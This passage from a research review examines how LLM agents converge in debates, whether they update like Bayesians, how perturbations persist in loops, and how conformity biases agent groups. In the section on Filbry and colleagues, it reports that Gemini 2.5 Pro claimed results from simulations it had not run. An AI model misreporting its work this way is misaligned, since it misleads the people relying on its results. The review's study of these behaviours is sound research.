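The predictions held, but only because the prompt and the program supplied the assumptions, including what GPT-5-mini should aim for and how far it should move. In a real negotiation, an agent would have to infer its target from a sentence such as "get the best terms for the contractor", nobody would know its geometry, and it might start echoing its partner halfway through. Cosentino and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not directly explain" how language models work together on open-ended reasoning, writing or coding.

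### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied real dialogue, though not to test the two-agent model. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into. They had two agents debate 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns each, one in favour and the other against. The agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed play, which covered 17 pairings of seven models.

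To compare the replies, Ko and Geiping converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They subtracted each topic's average embedding so that a model's position would not simply reflect the topic.

In self-play, each model's last replies, or endpoints, tended to fall in a region of their own. Ko and Geiping's main measure of this divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own endpoints, and they count any score above 1 as separation. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the average squared distance includes the model's own spread. The score therefore cannot fall below 1, and two identical clouds of points would score 2. Four of the eight models in self-play scored less than 2. Other checks give better evidence of separate regions. Endpoints clustered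 by model slightly more than chance would produce, repeated runs ended in similar places, and the regions also appeared when neither agent had a side to defend.

In mixed play, Ko and Geiping compared where each model ended up with the two models' self-play endpoints on the same topic.

| Measure | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction: how much closer together the two models ended than in self-play | 23.6% | −1.3% (Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash) to 68.0% (GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano) |
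| Pull: how far a model moved along the line towards its partner's endpoint | about 0.46 of the distance | 0.27 (Claude Haiku) to 0.67 (GPT-4.1 nano) |
| Sideways movement: how far a model ended from that line | 0.82 of the distance | 0.73 (Claude Haiku) to 0.89 (Grok 4.1) |

The influence was also visible in the text. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. In a debate about banning phones, Haiku asked whether the two agents had really tested their consensus, and Gemini Flash Lite praised this "critical metacognitive insight".

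Comparing these results with the two-agent model requires treating the self-play endpoints as the agents' objectives. This is only an analogy, because a self-play endpoint is where a conversation happened to end. The prompts had given the agents quite different aims, to argue for and against a policy. Ko and Geiping also recall that copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other usually drifted into thanking each other and then into exchanging symbols, though presumably no one had set this as a goal.

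If the analogy is accepted, two qualitative predictions hold. The models partly converged, and some pulled harder than others. The numbers fit less well. With small steps, the two-agent model predicts that both agents settle at almost the same point, a contraction of nearly 100 per cent. Larger steps leave a gap. If two equally strong agents each cover a share *k* of the distance to their own target on every turn, the remaining gap is

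*k*/(2 − *k*)

of the original one. A contraction of 23.6 per cent would require *k* = 0.87, so each agent would almost overwrite the other. But each would then rest only 12 per cent of the way towards its partner's target, not 46 per cent.

### How far sideways a compromise can go

The sideways movement provides a sharper test. Suppose the two geometries commute, meaning that S_WS_U = S_US_W. The matrices then share the same principal directions, and the agents' compromise can be worked out separately in each one. If W corrects with strength *a*ᵢ in direction *i* and U with strength *b*ᵢ, the resting point lies a share

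*c*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ/(*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ)

of the way from W's target to U's. Let *p*ᵢ be the part of the squared gap that lies in direction *i*, so that these parts add up to 1. The pull along the line between the targets is then the weighted average of the shares,

*α* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ,

and the sideways movement *δ*, measured as a fraction of the gap, satisfies

*δ*² = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − *α*)² = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ² − *α*².

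Every share lies between 0 and 1, so *c*ᵢ² is never larger than *c*ᵢ. Therefore

*δ*² ≤ *α* − *α*² = *α*(1 − *α*) ≤ 1/4,

and the sideways movement cannot exceed half the distance between the targets. In the contract, the shares were 1/4 and 1/2, which gives a sideways movement of only 1/8. The limit of 1/2 applies when one agent decides the support hours and the other decides the warranty. The argument assumes that the exchange has come to rest and that neither agent overshoots its target.

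The measured average of 0.82 is well above this limit. Taken at face value, it rules out geometries with shared principal directions, but not the two-agent model in general. For example, say W's ideal point is (0, 0) and U's is (1, 0). W is nearly indifferent to raising the first term if the second rises 1.6 times as much, and U is nearly indifferent to lowering the first term on the same condition. They will therefore settle near (0.5, 0.8), a sideways movement of 0.8. Since the model can produce almost any sideways movement with a suitable geometry, a result like this can't count for or against it until the geometry has been measured independently.

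Sampling noise could also explain most of the 0.82. In a space with many dimensions, three unrelated points are usually about equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The third corner is level with the midpoint of the opposite side and 0.87 side lengths from it. The measured averages of 0.46 and 0.82 are close to these values, so these two figures would be much the same if the models had simply written a different text each time.

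Ko and Geiping checked for this by replacing each mixed-play endpoint with the same model's self-play endpoint from another topic. The sideways movement was still 0.752, so the interaction added only about 0.065. When they first averaged the endpoints over topics, which cancels some of the random differences, sideways movement fell to 0.550 and contraction rose to 44.0 per cent. The averaging reversed which model appeared to pull harder in 7 of the 17 pairings. The contraction and the spread of Claude Haiku's habits are better evidence of influence, because unrelated texts would show neither.

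Another difference is that the agents in the mathematical model revise one shared proposal, while debaters write separate replies. Two replies can take the same position on a policy in very different words. Conversely, Grok's replies became similar to its partners' even though its answers to a questionnaire given after every turn stayed strongly in favour of the policy. Having both agents edit a single document would test the two-agent model more directly.

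### Do language models update like Bayesians?

The models of debate assume instead that agents revise their beliefs consistently, by counting answers or by Bayes' rule. Some theory supports this. According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), an ideal predictor trained on certain kinds of random sequences learns from its context by Bayesian inference, but this theorem does not cover ordinary prompts.

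An early test used the martingale property, which the theorem about debate also relies on. Suppose a model is given the results of 50 coin tosses and predicts the next one. It could instead generate the next 49 results and then predict the one after those. The generated results contain no new information, so the two predictions should agree on average.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this kind of test on models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. Given 50 observed results, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but many drifted when they generated 100. Most also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on synthetic patient records. Falck and colleagues concluded that these models were not Bayesian learners, although they tested only small artificial data sets.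 They also pointed out that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step goes wrong at least once in 22 per cent of runs of 25 steps and 63 per cent of runs of 100.

Passing the test doesn't show that a model learns well, because a model that always said 50 per cent would pass too.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the failures also occur in more ordinary uses. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. The average probabilities it gave to the options shifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt removed most of the early drift. Agents in a debate receive a similar batch of first answers, though with arguments attached. Kim and colleagues note that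 stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

The order of the evidence also matters. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) found that models behave like Bayesians only on average over different orders of the same context. A harness that always lists the security report first may therefore get a different verdict from one that lists it last.

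Filbry and colleagues ran more recent experiments of their own. In one, a model had to identify an invented protein from up to six experiments. The prompt stated each protein's starting probability and the distribution of its measurements, so Bayes' rule gave the exact probabilities. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal reasoner, which also chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, the newer models came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner throughout.

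In a harder version, the probabilities had no simple formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a suitable simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

As with GPT-5-mini, the prompt supplied all the numbers, but an agent in a debate has to judge for itself how much an argument should change its mind. Filbry and colleagues tested something closer to this in an animal guessing game, comparing a model's beliefs with what its own judgements of each clue implied. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten clues when it reasoned. Bayesian updating is therefore a more reasonable assumption for current reasoning models than for the models of 2024, at least when the evidence comes in short, clear pieces.

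Another of their results may matter more for teams. They asked models for the probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers were consistent. A model that gives 60 per cent to one outcome and 50 per cent to its opposite, for instance, would pay $1.10 for two bets that together return exactly $1. When the questions came in separate chats, the answers were inconsistent in more than half the cases for almost every model and rule tested. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Agents in a team also work in separate contexts, so even copies of one model don't share a consistent set of beliefs. A coordinator that needs several related probabilities should have one agent estimate them together.

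### Feeding text back into a model

With small enough steps, the two-agent model predicts that the starting point doesn't matter and that the effect of any disturbance fades. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) disturbed a simpler system, in which GPT-4o mini continued its own text for 30 steps, and sorted the outcomes into clusters of similar texts. Even without a disturbance, two runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time. Any study that compares single runs needs to measure this variation first.

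Inserting about 40 tokens of text that suited the conversation was enough to make half of the runs end in a different cluster from their undisturbed twins. How often the change lasted depended on how much text the harness kept. With only the latest 12,000 characters in the context, inserting 400 tokens permanently moved 36 per cent of runs out of their original cluster. With the full history, inserting 400 tokens permanently moved about 50 per cent, and inserting 1,500 tokens moved 75 to 80 per cent.

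The two-agent model assumes that an agent responds only to the latest proposal. A harness that passes on only the current draft fits this assumption better than one that keeps the whole conversation, because an early remark in the conversation can influence every later turn.

Loops also show that a repeating pattern can arise without conflict. Ko and Geiping describe earlier research in which a model that repeatedly paraphrased a text ended up alternating between two versions. Two agents with different targets would also alternate between two drafts, so a designer who sees this pattern should first check whether a single agent produces it too.

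### Predicting a group from one agent's choices

The mathematical models that have predicted best so far use inputs measured from the agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five rounds, so there are 1,365 possible memories, counting shorter ones from early in the game. Flint and colleagues put each memory into a prompt and recorded the probability that the language model would choose each word. They could then simulate large groups without running the language model again, and the simulations closely matched the groups of real agents used to check them.

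For very large groups, they described the game with a mean-field equation, which tracks the shares of agents in each state and ignores chance:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The equation predicts one outcome for each model and pair of words, and the simulations always produced that outcome above a certain group size. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the groups that reached agreement settled on "African" 59.9 per cent of the time with 3 agents, 72.0 per cent with 10, 98.1 per cent with 100 and practically always with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

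The mean-field equation predicted two cases in which large groups of Llama agents never agreed. But most teams have three to ten agents, and at that size the result often depends on chance. A designer would do better to simulate such a team many times using the measured probabilities than to rely on the equation.

Flint and colleagues also tried a standard theory in which each agent has a fixed preference. It predicts that groups exaggerate their members' preferences, and they often did. But it did not predict that neutral agents would sometimes form a biased group, or that a group would sometimes reverse its members' preference. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The theory failed because the agents' choices depended on what they remembered.

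De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, needed only two measured numbers. They showed an agent the current opinions of the whole group and asked which of two opinions it supported. Let *m* be the share of the group that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second. For nearly all combinations of nine models and about 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed the curve

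*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1},

where *β* measures conformity and *h* the agent's own bias. With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent facing an evenly split group chooses the first opinion 60 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of the group supports the second opinion, it chooses the first only 4 per cent of the time. The group therefore stays with an opinion that its members slightly disfavour.

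A group's resting points satisfy *m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]. For *β* = 2, a group can stably hold the opinion its agents are biased against as long as *h* is smaller than about 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues tested the predicted stability boundary by starting groups with 95 per cent of agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 pairs of opinions for each language model. Groups tended to stay on that side where the equation predicted it would be stable, and otherwise moved to the opinion they were biased towards.

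In both studies, the agents only chose between two options and did not exchange arguments. In this limited setting, the mathematical models' qualitative predictions held, as did some of their numerical predictions.

### Changing the words or the model

The measured numbers change easily with the model and the topic, even when the form of the equation stays the same. In the word game, single agents of all four models treated "her" and "his" almost alike, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". In De Marzo and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on the opinion they disfavoured when the question was about gender, but not when it was about renewable energy versus fossil fuels. Llama 3.1 8B agents did not get stuck on either side of the gender question.

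Newer models do not always match the theory more closely. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3 on Falck and colleagues' coin test, possibly because of their training to follow instructions. In Filbry and colleagues' experiments, switching on reasoning in the same model reduced a large error to almost none. Prompt design also strongly affected whether repeated rewriting converged or wandered in research cited by Ko and Geiping.

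A designer who applies a paper's values of *β* and *h* to a different prompt or model may therefore predict the wrong outcome. Both values need to be measured again whenever the prompt or the model changes.

### Estimating an objective gap from text

Cosentino and colleagues suggest estimating the objective gap and the geometries by probing the agents. The contract between the shop and its contractor shows how it could work. An experimenter gives one agent many different drafts, each in a fresh context, and records how it changes them. If the two-agent model is right, the changes follow

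change = −*K*(draft − target),

where *K* = ηS is the step size multiplied by the prompt geometry. The two factors don't need to be separated, because only their product affects the outcome.

Suppose the contractor's agent changes a draft with 0.4 on the support-hours scale to 0.3, and one with 1.0 to 0.75. It removes a quarter of the value each time, so *K* = 0.25 and its target is 0. The shop's agent changes 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7, covering half the distance to 1 each time, so *K* = 0.5 and its target is 1. The gap between the targets is 1, and the two-agent model predicts that a negotiation will settle into alternating between 0.6 and 0.8. No probe started from a draft at either value, so running the negotiation would be a real test of the prediction.

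With *d* terms, there are *d*² unknown entries in *K* and *d* in the target, and each draft supplies *d* equations. The experimenter therefore needs at least *d* + 1 drafts, each repeated several times to average out the noise. The minimum is three drafts for the two terms hours and warranty, but 385 for an embedding with 384 numbers, many of which reflect style more than substance. For texts without numerical terms, it would be better to score each draft on a few questions, such as how strongly it favours the shop. The fitted matrices would also show whether the two geometries commute, and so whether the limit of one half on sideways movement applies.

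The probes can also show that the mathematical model is wrong. If an agent leaves every draft between 0 and 0.3 unchanged, it has a range of acceptable outcomes instead of a single target. If it changes the same draft differently after a long exchange, its edits depend on its history, and probes in a fresh context will give misleading results.

Finally, the experimenter should reword each role prompt several times and repeat the probes. If rewording shifts an agent's estimated target by almost as much as the gap between the two sides' targets, that gap reflects the wording more than the agents' goals, and a prediction based on one version of the prompts is unlikely to hold for another.
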